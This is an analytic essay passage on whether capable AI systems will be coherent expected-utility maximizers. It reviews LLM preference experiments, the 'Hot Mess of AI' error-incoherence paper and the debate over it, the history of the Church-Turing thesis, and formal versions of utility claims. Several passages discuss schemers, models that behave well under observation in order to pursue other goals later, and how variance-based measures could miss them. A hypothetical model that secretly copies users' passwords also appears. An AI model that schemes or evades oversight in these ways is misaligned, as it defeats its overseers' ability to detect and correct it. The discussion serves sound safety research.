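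Zhou and Ackerman largely rule out the possibility that the models were already doing their best for both rewards, because the exhortation improved the work and the preferred rewards did not. It is harder to rule out a strong aversion to effort. Models worked no better when the difference in utility was larger, and even a chance to save 1,000 lives led to no better writing than no reward. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that a larger reward might still have an effect. The models might also not have believed in the sponsor. But harmful rewards did change the quality of the writing, so the models were at least responding to what the prompt said about rewards. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference either.

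Other studies have found that models' preferences carry over to some settings but not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences from 15 kinds of economic choice and finds that they don't carry over directly to strategic games. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues used models' medical decisions to infer how much weight the models gave to different errors. Many models were fairly consistent but were often poor at describing the objectives their decisions implied.

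*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) is a possible counterexample, because it found that models' reports of how motivated they were matched the tasks they chose. But a model may report more motivation for tasks it expects to do well. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

None of this refutes the claim that the models' choices are coherent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between options, and the models' choices between outcomes fitted a utility function about as well as before. Someone could even call the writing optimal by saying that the models value a normal amount of effort for its own sake. This follows Shah's reasoning, and it keeps the utility function but makes it useless for predicting what the models will do in a new setting.

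The experiment is instead evidence against inferring goals from coherent answers. The argument about AI depends on agents being goal-directed, so the same ranking of outcomes has to guide an agent whether it is answering a question, writing an essay or running a business. The tests for cycles and completeness don't measure whether it does. Mazeika and colleagues came closer with their open-ended questions, but naming a painting to save is still stating a preference. A more direct test would give a model a budget and several days of work, then check whether its spending made the outcomes it had ranked highly more likely.

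Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. They are right about dangers that depend on a model working hard toward its own ends. But a model that allocates medical aid or screens job applicants can do harm just by choosing, so a ranking of nationalities might matter even if it never leads the model to write better essays. They also did not test the most capable models of the time, the ones most relevant to a forecast about advanced systems.

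### Training models on the axioms

The rise in coherence with scale supports the argument about AI only if capability causes that rise. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training models directly for coherence. A developer would give a model artificial choice problems, measure how far its answers depart from a set of axioms, and penalize the departure during training. The developer wouldn't need correct answers or human ratings, since representation theorems guarantee that a model that satisfies the axioms acts as if it had some objective.

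One penalty concerns probabilities and equals the largest loss that can be guaranteed by dividing a dollar in stakes among bets. Yudkowsky's bettor, who gives heads a 60% chance and tails 70%, would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if the coin lands heads, and 35 cents for one worth 50 cents if it lands tails. Exactly one ticket pays, so the bettor spends 65 cents to get 50 and loses 15. No other division of the dollar guarantees a larger loss, so the penalty is 0.15.

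Another penalty is for inconsistent shopping choices. Suppose a model has $10 a day to spend on fruit. On the first day an apple costs $1 and a pear $2, and it buys two apples and four pears. On the second day the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so the model seems to prefer each basket to the other. Andrews would measure this contradiction by how far the budgets must shrink before it disappears. Here they must shrink to 80%, which gives a penalty of 0.2. A further penalty depends on whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can explain how a model divides money between uncertain investments.

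Andrews stresses that coherence does not determine the model's objective, which could be terrible, so developers would still need other kinds of training. He also says that choosing the axioms is a substantive decision. For instance, the standard axioms forbid an aversion to unknown risks, which some people would want in a cautious system.

The same is true of completeness. If a model had a gap in its preferences and picked arbitrarily between baskets, its choices would sometimes be inconsistent and penalized, so this training would tend to close gaps. Thornley and his collaborators instead reward models for keeping certain gaps open. If both methods work on advanced models, whether those models have complete preferences will depend on what developers chose to reward.

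Coherence in models trained this way would be poor evidence that capability alone produces it. A low rate of preference cycles would mostly show that the penalty had worked, much as a high exam score means little if the student has practiced on the same questions. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest using their ladders as a training signal, which would spoil them as a test in the same way. Advanced systems could still turn out to be coherent, as forecast, because correction by an agent's makers is one of the three routes that Grace describes. But their coherence would then result from a choice that developers could have made differently.

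To test whether capability produces coherence, researchers should therefore use models whose training they know. They could train models of several sizes on the same data, without rewarding consistency, and give each the ladder test. They could also penalize violations of one axiom, such as transitivity, and measure another, such as independence. If the more capable models improved more on the axiom that the training did not target, capability would be the more likely explanation. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to run such a comparison on the leading models.

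## The 2026 study that measured incoherence as variance in errors

Another way to study coherence is to ask whether a system fails in the same way each time. This line of research began when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, questioned the assumption that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal single-mindedly. He pointed out that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans. He suggested that agents in general tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory.

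### A survey of 60 entities

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in all: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis.

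Within each group (living things, organizations and machine learning models), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. Models also ranked as far less coherent than living things of similar intelligence.

It is less clear what the participants meant by coherence. The instructions asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can rate high on one of these criteria and low on another. An organization, for example, may have many complicated goals without working against itself. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had interpreted the question differently. He also suggested that people may rank clever animals low on coherence because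 they don't understand what the animals are doing. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that puzzle us.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that intelligent machines would be harmless. Sohl-Dickstein himself describes an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently is therefore more effective than one with a capability of 10 that applies 80% (30 versus 8). One reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the essay that reported the survey, objected that its reassuring conclusion also requires that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is more coherent. That premise looks false, since people have harmed many simpler animals.

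### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis in statistical terms, and he later helped turn it into a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results vary around their average. The paper's main measure, now called error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance:

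error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

where the sums run over all the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same errors on every attempt. A score of 1 means that its average result is correct and all its error comes from variation.

Suppose two models each write a program many times, and ten tests check each attempt. A failed test counts as an error of 1 and a passed test as 0. The steady model always passes the same nine tests and fails the tenth. The erratic model passes each test on 90% of attempts.

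| Average over the ten tests | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

The erratic model's average result on each test is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.01. The remaining 0.09 of its error is variance. Running it again will usually fix a mistake, whereas the steady model makes the same mistakes on every run.

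This is the formula that Hägele and colleagues use for coding. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a version based on probabilities:

E[CE(y, f)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)].

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives on one attempt, and f̄ is the geometric mean of f over all attempts, rescaled to add up to 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the variance. A version with squared differences gave similar results.

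### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025 as part of a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about how the model would respond to situations such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten random sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three attempts with each set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance in generating the answer.

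The study's strongest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This held for every task and every leading model measured. Models answered some of the safety questions in their own words. These answers had no agreed target from which to calculate bias, but they generally varied more on questions that drew longer reasoning.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. More frequent mistakes alone would not, because if the erratic model's failure rate rose from 10% to 40% on every test, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA and SWE-bench question at the median amount of reasoning or action. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups performed about equally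 well.

This comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A question may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that need a long one. Long attempts at that question would then vary more, whichever model produced them. Hägele and colleagues also changed the amount of reasoning directly, by raising the reasoning budget that the companies let users set. This slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning is therefore reliably correlated with error-incoherence, but making a model reason longer doesn't generally make its errors less consistent.

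Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, as statistical theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging is much less practical for an AI system acting in the world, which often can't undo an action and try again.

### Mixed results on model size

The results on model size bear more directly on the forecast that advanced systems will be coherent, but they are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as size increased, though they call this trend noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Google's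 Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

The synthetic experiment gave a cleaner result. Hägele and colleagues trained small language models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a valley-shaped function. At each step, a model read its current position as a string of digits and wrote out the next move. The trained models made 2,048 moves from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, the bias in the final positions fell much faster than the variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

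However, the variance in this experiment comes from the different starting points, not from variation between repeated attempts. The models always chose the most probable next digit or sign, so a model that started twice from the same point would follow the same path both times. Suppose a model always stopped slightly short of the lowest point. If the starting points lay evenly around the lowest point, the average final position would be exactly right, and the measure would count this consistent mistake as variance.

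In the 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis and says that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of its experiments. One of the paper's authors replied that two of the three main settings show a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. But those two are the 2023 survey, which measured opinions, and the synthetic experiment, which used tiny models on an artificial task. The author acknowledged that the evidence from language models on ordinary benchmarks is mixed.

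### The objections to the measure

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets absorbed in French poetry while the reactor melts down. They make an exception for bad goals that developers reward by mistake, which they think deserve relatively more attention.

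RobertM argues that the paper reaches this forecast by switching between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. Under the technical definition, a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken program that gives the same answer to every question. The author who replied agreed about the program but said that a rock has no score until someone specifies what it should achieve. David Johnston, who defended the paper, answered that the paper concerns highly capable systems, so it hardly matters how the measure treats very simple ones. This is a reasonable defense of the forecast, but a low incoherence score still isn't evidence that a system has a purpose.

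The opposite case is a nearly perfect model. If a model fails each test once in a thousand attempts, its squared bias is 0.000001 and its variance is about 0.001, so its error-incoherence is 0.999. RobertM gives almost the same figures and asks why they should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue harmful goals. The author replied that such figures would be good news, because any goal the model pursued against its training would vary between copies and from moment to moment.

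That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. If the model's rare failure is always the same, such as copying the user's passwords to a hidden file, its score is still 0.999. The variance reflects the difference between failed and successful attempts, so it can be large even when the failures are identical.

Another participant pointed out that randomizing is sometimes the best strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, no opponent can exploit a player who chooses each move at random with equal odds. This ideal player looks incoherent if an analyst treats each move as an outcome, but makes no error if the analyst compares the player's odds with the ideal odds. As with Shah's twitching robot, the result depends on what the analyst counts as an outcome.

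The most important objection for safety is about schemers, AI systems that behave well under observation so that they can pursue a different goal later. RobertM says the paper "basically assumes away" this possibility. The author disagreed, arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, which the measure would count as bias. Each point is correct for different data. If the measurements include frequent betrayals by the schemer, the bias will show. But if a schemer answers honestly in every test and makes only occasional careless mistakes, its measured errors will be mostly variance.

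### Whether capabilities generalize further than goals

Johnston gives the best argument that the ratio is still informative. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect capabilities to generalize further than goals, so that a system in a new situation stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Such a system would usually fail consistently, because it could still pursue that goal effectively and would have little reason to act at random. Johnston mentions an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game when its designers wanted it to reach a coin. If capabilities don't generalize further than goals, a system in a new situation is more likely to be confused, and its errors may be erratic. High variance with low bias would then be evidence against the view that capabilities generalize further.

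RobertM replied that both bias and variance should fall as models improve, that it isn't clear which will fall faster, and that either result is compatible with schemers. This doesn't refute Johnston's argument, since evidence can make a hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. But RobertM also called the paper's evidence on the question extremely weak. One reason is that most of its tasks give a model no obvious opportunity to pursue a rival goal. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong has usually just failed to work out the answer, so the error is little evidence of what it would do if it understood a situation well and wanted the wrong thing.

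The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so Hägele and colleagues expect producing one to take considerable effort. RobertM's post includes a rebuttal, written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. The author agreed and said that this was the point, since every useful property takes work. But then rarity gives no reason to expect training to instill the right goal before the ability to pursue goals, because both are rare.

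### What the new name changed

One reader of the post compared the paper to a mistake described in the 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". In the reader's summary, researchers build something, name it after a familiar feature of the human mind, and then announce discoveries about that feature. One of the paper's authors largely accepted the complaint about the name. They wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that the paper had not studied other relevant kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

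The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues also rewrote the accompanying blog post. The original post, which RobertM quotes, had a heading stating that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence". The new heading says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. The old usage remains in places, and the paper's conclusion still says that smarter models "are not consistently more coherent".

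The new name removes several objections. If error-incoherence is only a ratio, it isn't absurd for a broken program to score 0 or a nearly perfect one to score 0.999. The name also helps resolve a question from readers, who asked how models could be becoming less coherent while companies were training them to stay on track through longer and longer tasks. If a model's failure rate on each test fell from 40% to 0.1%, it would be far more dependable on a long task, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.6 to 0.999.

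The paper has little to do with coherence in the sense of the utility axioms. Someone with the coffee drinker's circular preferences could make the same circular choices every day without any variance. Unlike the forced-choice experiments, the paper also doesn't test whether a model's stated preferences fit a single ranking.

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for the 2026 ICLR conference uses the new term but still forecasts that future AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In Carnap's terms, the authors no longer claim that their measure closely resembles the ordinary concept of coherence, but they still claim that it is fruitful, because it helps predict how advanced AI will fail. Changing the name can't establish that the measure has this predictive value.

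The two sides also disagree about what evidence should guide such a forecast. The author who answered RobertM in detail trusts trends measured in small systems more than thought experiments about superintelligence, and notes that trends in overall error have often held as models grew. RobertM thinks that experiments on small systems are almost no guide to systems capable enough to be dangerous. The trend in overall error may well continue, but the forecast also assumes that the mistakes of today's models are the same kind as the failures people fear.

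The coin game suggests a more direct test. An experimenter could train agents of several sizes on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, then move the coin and run each agent many times. If the larger agents reliably ran past the coin to the right, that would support the view that capabilities generalize further than goals. If they wandered or stopped in different places, that would support the hot mess theory. The experimenter would need to record where each failed run ended, because the ratio alone can't show whether the failures were alike.

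## How a definition of computability won agreement without an experiment

In the 1930s, logicians gave an exact definition to the informal idea of a procedure that a person can carry out by rote. Nobody ran an experiment, and people still dispute whether anyone has proved the definition correct. Yet in 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing reported that logicians agreed on it, and they still do. People who hope for similar agreement about "rational" or "agent" can learn from how this happened.

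### Rote procedures and three ways to define them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) calls a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces the result in finitely many steps, could in principle be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an effective method, but "look for a clever proof" is not, because finding one takes ingenuity.

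This description was good enough for finding effective methods, since people could recognize one when they saw it. But in 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method of deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. Showing that no such method exists would mean proving something about all effective methods. That requires an exact definition of an effective method, and logicians soon had three.

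- *Lambda-definability.* Alonzo Church used a small formal language in which one calculates by repeated substitution. The number 3, for example, is an instruction to apply something three times, and adding 2 means applying it twice more.
- *Recursiveness.* Kurt Gödel, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, used sets of equations. From x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, one can work out any sum by substituting numbers and replacing equals with equals.
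- *Turing machines.* Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into squares, following a finite table of rules. To add 1 to a number written as a row of strokes, it moves along the row to the first blank square, writes a stroke and stops.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions cover every function a person can calculate by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a person can follow a Turing machine's table by rote.

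### Why Gödel rejected Church's definition and accepted Turing's

Church and his student Stephen Kleene became confident in lambda-definability by trying examples. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen, 2026) recounts that Church had almost convinced himself that his language could not express even the subtraction of 1. Kleene found a way in 1932, while at the dentist's. Kleene recalled that after that, they could define everything they tried.

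When Church proposed that "effectively calculable" should mean lambda-definable, Gödel called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church answered that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that lambda-definability included it. In 1934 Gödel presented the recursive functions, though he was not convinced that they included every effectively calculable function. Church and Kleene then proved that the recursive functions and the lambda-definable functions are the same. This was a real test of Church's proposal, because he had committed himself before seeing Gödel's definition.

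Even so, Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's work. Turing had proved that his machines compute the same functions as Church's language, so Gödel can't have preferred Turing's definition for covering more functions. Turing added a reason to think that the definition left out nothing computable.

Turing began with a person doing a calculation and asked what that person can do in a single step. Someone multiplying two long numbers looks at a few digits, remembers a carry, writes a digit and moves on. Turing assumed that such a person

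- can tell apart only finitely many symbols;
- can see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time;
- is in one of finitely many relevant states of mind, which together with the visible symbols determines the next step;
- changes at most one symbol in each elementary step.

He then described a machine with the same limits and showed that an ordinary Turing machine, which looks at one square at a time, can imitate it by taking more steps. If the assumptions are true, a Turing machine can therefore do any calculation that a person can do by rote.

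The assumption about states of mind invites the most doubt. Turing replied that the person could stop after any step and leave a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper would determine the rest of the calculation, so Turing could make the argument without mentioning the mind. Gödel later objected that minds keep developing and that the number of their distinguishable states might grow without limit. But nobody has found a function that a person can calculate by rote and a Turing machine cannot.

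### How equivalent definitions can share a mistake

The logician Georg Kreisel thought that the equivalence of the definitions gave the thesis little support, since they might all share the same systematic error. An episode from the 1920s shows that this worry is reasonable. Logicians had defined the primitive recursive functions, which one builds up by simple repetition, as one builds multiplication from addition and powers from multiplication. These functions do not include every calculable function, though one might have hoped they did.

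In 1928 Ackermann described a calculable function that is not primitive recursive. A simple function of the same kind starts with 1 + 1, 2 × 2, 3³ and a tower of four 4s, using a faster-growing operation at each step. Each operation is primitive recursive, but the function itself grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

The primitive recursive functions also have several equivalent definitions. For instance, they are exactly the functions that a computer program can calculate if the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop begins. Two equivalent definitions can therefore both be too narrow, because they leave out the same computable functions. Turing's analysis guards against this kind of error by giving a reason for each restriction.

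### Whether the thesis can be proved

Some logicians have tried to replace Turing's informal argument with a proof. In 1980 Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, stated four axioms for machines that work in discrete steps, including machines with many parts working at once. He proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them, though this result is about machines, not people.

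Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a proof in 2008 closer to the original thesis. Three of their axioms describe procedures that move from one state to the next in steps of limited complexity. Another allows only plainly computable operations at the start, which prevents a procedure from beginning with, say, a complete list of answers to an unsolvable problem. In *Exact Exploration* (2024), first published in 2010, they and Andreas Blass strengthened the result by showing that a procedure can be simulated using only the operations available to it.

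The computer scientist Peter Shor objected that someone still has to justify the axioms, which do not cover probabilistic or quantum computation. Gurevich (2019), in *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true*, replies that the proof concerns algorithms as people understood them in the 1930s. He doubts that any such thesis could hold for every kind of algorithm, because the concept keeps expanding. Google Translate, for example, keeps learning, and a fixed Turing machine that matched all its future output would have to translate slang that does not exist yet.

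The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, even for the original thesis, a proof of this kind convinces only people who already accept that the axioms are a satisfactory account of effective calculation, and that claim is another unproved thesis of much the same kind. Turing said that all arguments for his thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and he placed its status somewhere between a theorem and a definition.

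Kleene thought that the thesis could not be proved because "effectively calculable" is vague. The logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out that every textbook accepts a proof of the converse, which contains the same vague phrase, so vagueness alone doesn't rule out a proof. The axioms still require some judgment, but they make it easier. Most people can say with some confidence whether a person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, while hardly anyone could say directly whether every calculable function is lambda-definable.

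### The many definitions of randomness

Equivalent definitions do not always end a dispute. An infinite sequence of coin tosses can be random because it is statistically typical, because no short program can generate its opening stretches, or because no betting strategy can make unlimited money from it. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) explains that Per Martin-Löf based his definition on typicality, and that later definitions based on the other two ideas turned out to be equivalent to it. This looks much like the history of computability.

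However, small technical changes to these definitions produce different notions of randomness, and several of those also have equivalent formulations. Convergence is therefore much weaker evidence that any one notion is the right one. Claus-Peter Schnorr proposed a rival thesis for one of the alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* describes. Porter (2016), in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, rejects all such theses and argues against judging a definition of randomness by whether it captures the intuitive conception.

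### Several routes to expected utility

Yudkowsky argues that expected utility resembles computability. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he compares the theorems that support it to many spotlights shining on the same structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from lotteries with known probabilities, Savage starts from preferences without known probabilities, and Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from policies that no other policy dominates. Cox's theorem concerns only beliefs, and derives the laws of probability from conditions such as the requirement that the order in which information arrives should not matter. If expected utility were an accident of one way of setting up the problem, it would be surprising for other ways to lead to it too.

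The three routes to expected utility are less independent than they look, though, because all three assume completeness. Someone who cannot rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album violates that assumption, so agreement among the routes is no evidence that such a person is irrational. This is Kreisel's worry about a shared error, which the primitive recursive functions illustrate.

The routes also share methods and assumptions. Savage's proof first derives probabilities and then uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Wald's theorem averages an agent's scores when the agent randomizes between policies, which is appropriate only if the scores already behave like utilities. At a more basic level, Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theories are otherwise quite different, both treat preferences between uncertain acts as fundamental. *Decision Theory without Representation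 Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) points this out and develops an alternative.

Theorists also had the expected utility formula in mind when they chose their axioms, which makes the axioms weaker evidence for it. Bernoulli had proposed the formula two centuries before von Neumann and Morgenstern found axioms for it, whereas Church made his offer to Gödel without knowing what definition Gödel would choose.

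Savage's theorem also doesn't fully deliver what coherence arguments need from it. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) shows that his framework can rate one act no higher than another even when the first is better in every relevant case. Suppose someone will draw a positive whole number, and each number has probability zero even though one of them is certain to come up. Savage's axioms allow this. One ticket gives a fixed prize, and another gives the same prize plus 1/n of utility if the number is n. The second ticket is better whichever number is drawn. But for any positive amount, only finitely many numbers give a gain above it, and together those numbers have probability zero. The expected gain is therefore smaller than every positive number, so it is zero, and the two tickets have equal expected utility.

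A forum post on the same result, *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), uses it to argue against the claim that maximizing expected utility protects agents from exploitation. The problem arises only with infinitely many possibilities, and a further axiom about probability would remove it, so it matters little for everyday choices. But the result does show that an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still choose a dominated option.

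Changing one axiom often leads to another well-behaved theory, as it does with randomness. Without completeness, an agent may act as if it had several utility functions. Economists have also found axioms for theories that permit the choices Allais defended. Petersen's agents depart from expected utility and still avoid dominated strategies when they know what is coming. Yudkowsky would otherwise have a strong reply, that a representation theorem is easy to find and only expected utility has results linking every departure from it to self-defeating behavior. The convergence is good evidence about how an agent should handle risk if it can already compare everything, but very little evidence that an agent must be able to do so.

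### Clear cases and the lack of an analysis like Turing's

Kleene kept failing to find a calculable function outside Church's definition, but Savage gave answers over lunch that violated his own axioms. When Ackermann's function fell outside an earlier definition, logicians looked for a wider one, whereas Savage kept his axioms and changed his answers. Anyone who doubts that Ackermann's function is calculable can work out its first few values by hand, but no such procedure shows whether it is rational to be unable to rank an egg and an album.

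People agree on even fewer borderline cases of "agent", as the thermostat wired backward showed. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* calls agency a slippery but useful concept with no commonly accepted formal definition. SJ Beard's essay *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026) focuses on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A reply objects to this focus because there are many other concepts of agency, such as active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats an agent as an active predictor.

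Money pumps are the closest arguments to Turing's analysis, since they also follow an agent one step at a time. But their premises are harder to accept than his. Gustafsson needs the premise that only the options still open should guide a choice, and critics reject it for reasons at least as plausible as the premise itself. Few people doubt Turing's premise that someone doing arithmetic can see only a limited number of digits at once.

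There may be no such analysis of agency to find. The forum essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which has general principles such as evolution but also many different mechanisms. Its author thinks that expected utility works well for ideal agents and sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. One critic answers that the flaws of expected utility are clues to a better theory, like the anomalies that preceded Einstein's. Another says that someone could have made the essay's argument about biology before Darwin. Both critics could be right, but physicists accepted Einstein's theory because it explained the anomalies, and no theory of limited agents has yet won agreement in that way.

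Turing also asked a narrower question, what a person can calculate by following rules, and his readers could check his assumptions against their own experience. The computer scientist Allen Newell later treated the equivalence of the definitions as evidence about what any machine could compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is arguably a fallacy, because the definitions were attempts to capture what people can do by rote. The argument about AI involves a similar step, from what rationality requires to how machines will behave. Even if an analysis of rational choice were as convincing as Turing's analysis of calculation, we would still need other evidence to know whether advanced AI systems would choose rationally.

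## Handing the dispute to AI systems

People who want to settle a dispute about coherence arguments can now give much of the work to AI systems, an option that the logicians who agreed on a definition of computability didn't have. AI systems can prove theorems about agents, run experiments on language models, and argue about whether a definition captures what people mean by "agent". These tasks address the questions of proof, fact and definitional adequacy, and their results are not equally easy for a person to check. A program can check a proof, even one that nobody has read. An expert can check an experiment with some effort, but there may be no reliable way to check a judgment about a definition.

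### Three formal versions of one claim

Mathematicians agree on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If an AI system proves it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, nobody has to read every line, however long the proof is. People only have to check that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis.

There is no such agreement about the claim "a powerful agent maximizes expected utility", because no definition of a powerful agent is widely accepted. An AI system trying to prove the claim would first have to choose a formal version of it, and it could reasonably choose any of these.

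- *History version.* An agent is a policy π that gives an action for every possible history over a fixed number of steps. For every π, powerful or not, there is a utility function U over histories such that E_π[U] ≥ E_π′[U] for every other policy π′.
- *Menu version.* An agent has strict preferences over finitely many options, and these preferences are transitive and contain no cycles. It is powerful if it never picks an option when the menu contains one it prefers, and it is willing to pick anything else. There is then a utility function u such that, on every menu, the options the agent is willing to pick are exactly those with the highest u.
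- *Target version.* An agent is a policy with a target G, which contains some but not all of the possible final outcomes. It is powerful if no other policy makes G more likely. There is then a utility function over final outcomes, not the same for all of them, whose expected value the agent maximizes.

The history version is true by Shah's construction, which rewards the agent for doing whatever its own policy prescribes.

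The menu version is false. Suppose the options are the Fabergé egg, the egg plus a dollar, and the wedding album, and the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone but has no other preferences among them. This is the preferential gap from Thornley's sweetening test, and no utility function can represent these preferences.

The target version is true. If outcomes in G have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, expected utility is the probability of G, which the agent maximizes by definition.

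A proof checker would accept the two proofs and the refutation, but it couldn't determine which version expresses the original claim. The history version holds even for the robot twitching on the floor, so it isn't specific to powerful agents. The menu version is close to the premise of the argument about AI, but it counts an agent as powerful merely for avoiding options it likes less than others on the menu, even if the agent achieves very little. The target version nearly assumes its conclusion. Its definition of power is also too strict, because it excludes a chess program that beats every human but occasionally misses a winning move.

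A small change can also reverse the result. The claim would be true if the menu version required only that the agent be willing to pick every option with the highest utility, and allowed it to be willing to pick others too. Since the preferences contain no cycles, we can list the options so that each one comes above everything it beats, then number them from the bottom and use the numbers as utilities. In the example, the egg could get 1, the album 2 and the egg plus a dollar 3. The agent is always willing to pick the option with the highest number on a menu. So an agent with preferential gaps could act as a utility maximizer without going against its preferences. Whether that makes it a utility maximizer is much the same question that Wentworth and Petersen disagreed about.

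*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It gives the truth of the Riemann hypothesis as a standard example of a question that is not conceptual, and includes "Does formalization X faithfully represent intuitive concept Y?" among its examples of conceptual questions.

AI provers can still help with that question indirectly. A prover could write a hundred variants of the claim, prove or disprove as many as it can, and report which changes of wording make a true statement false. Provers also have to state every assumption. Thornley complained that the argument about AI left out completeness, and an author who wrote that argument in Lean could not have left it out by accident.

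### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

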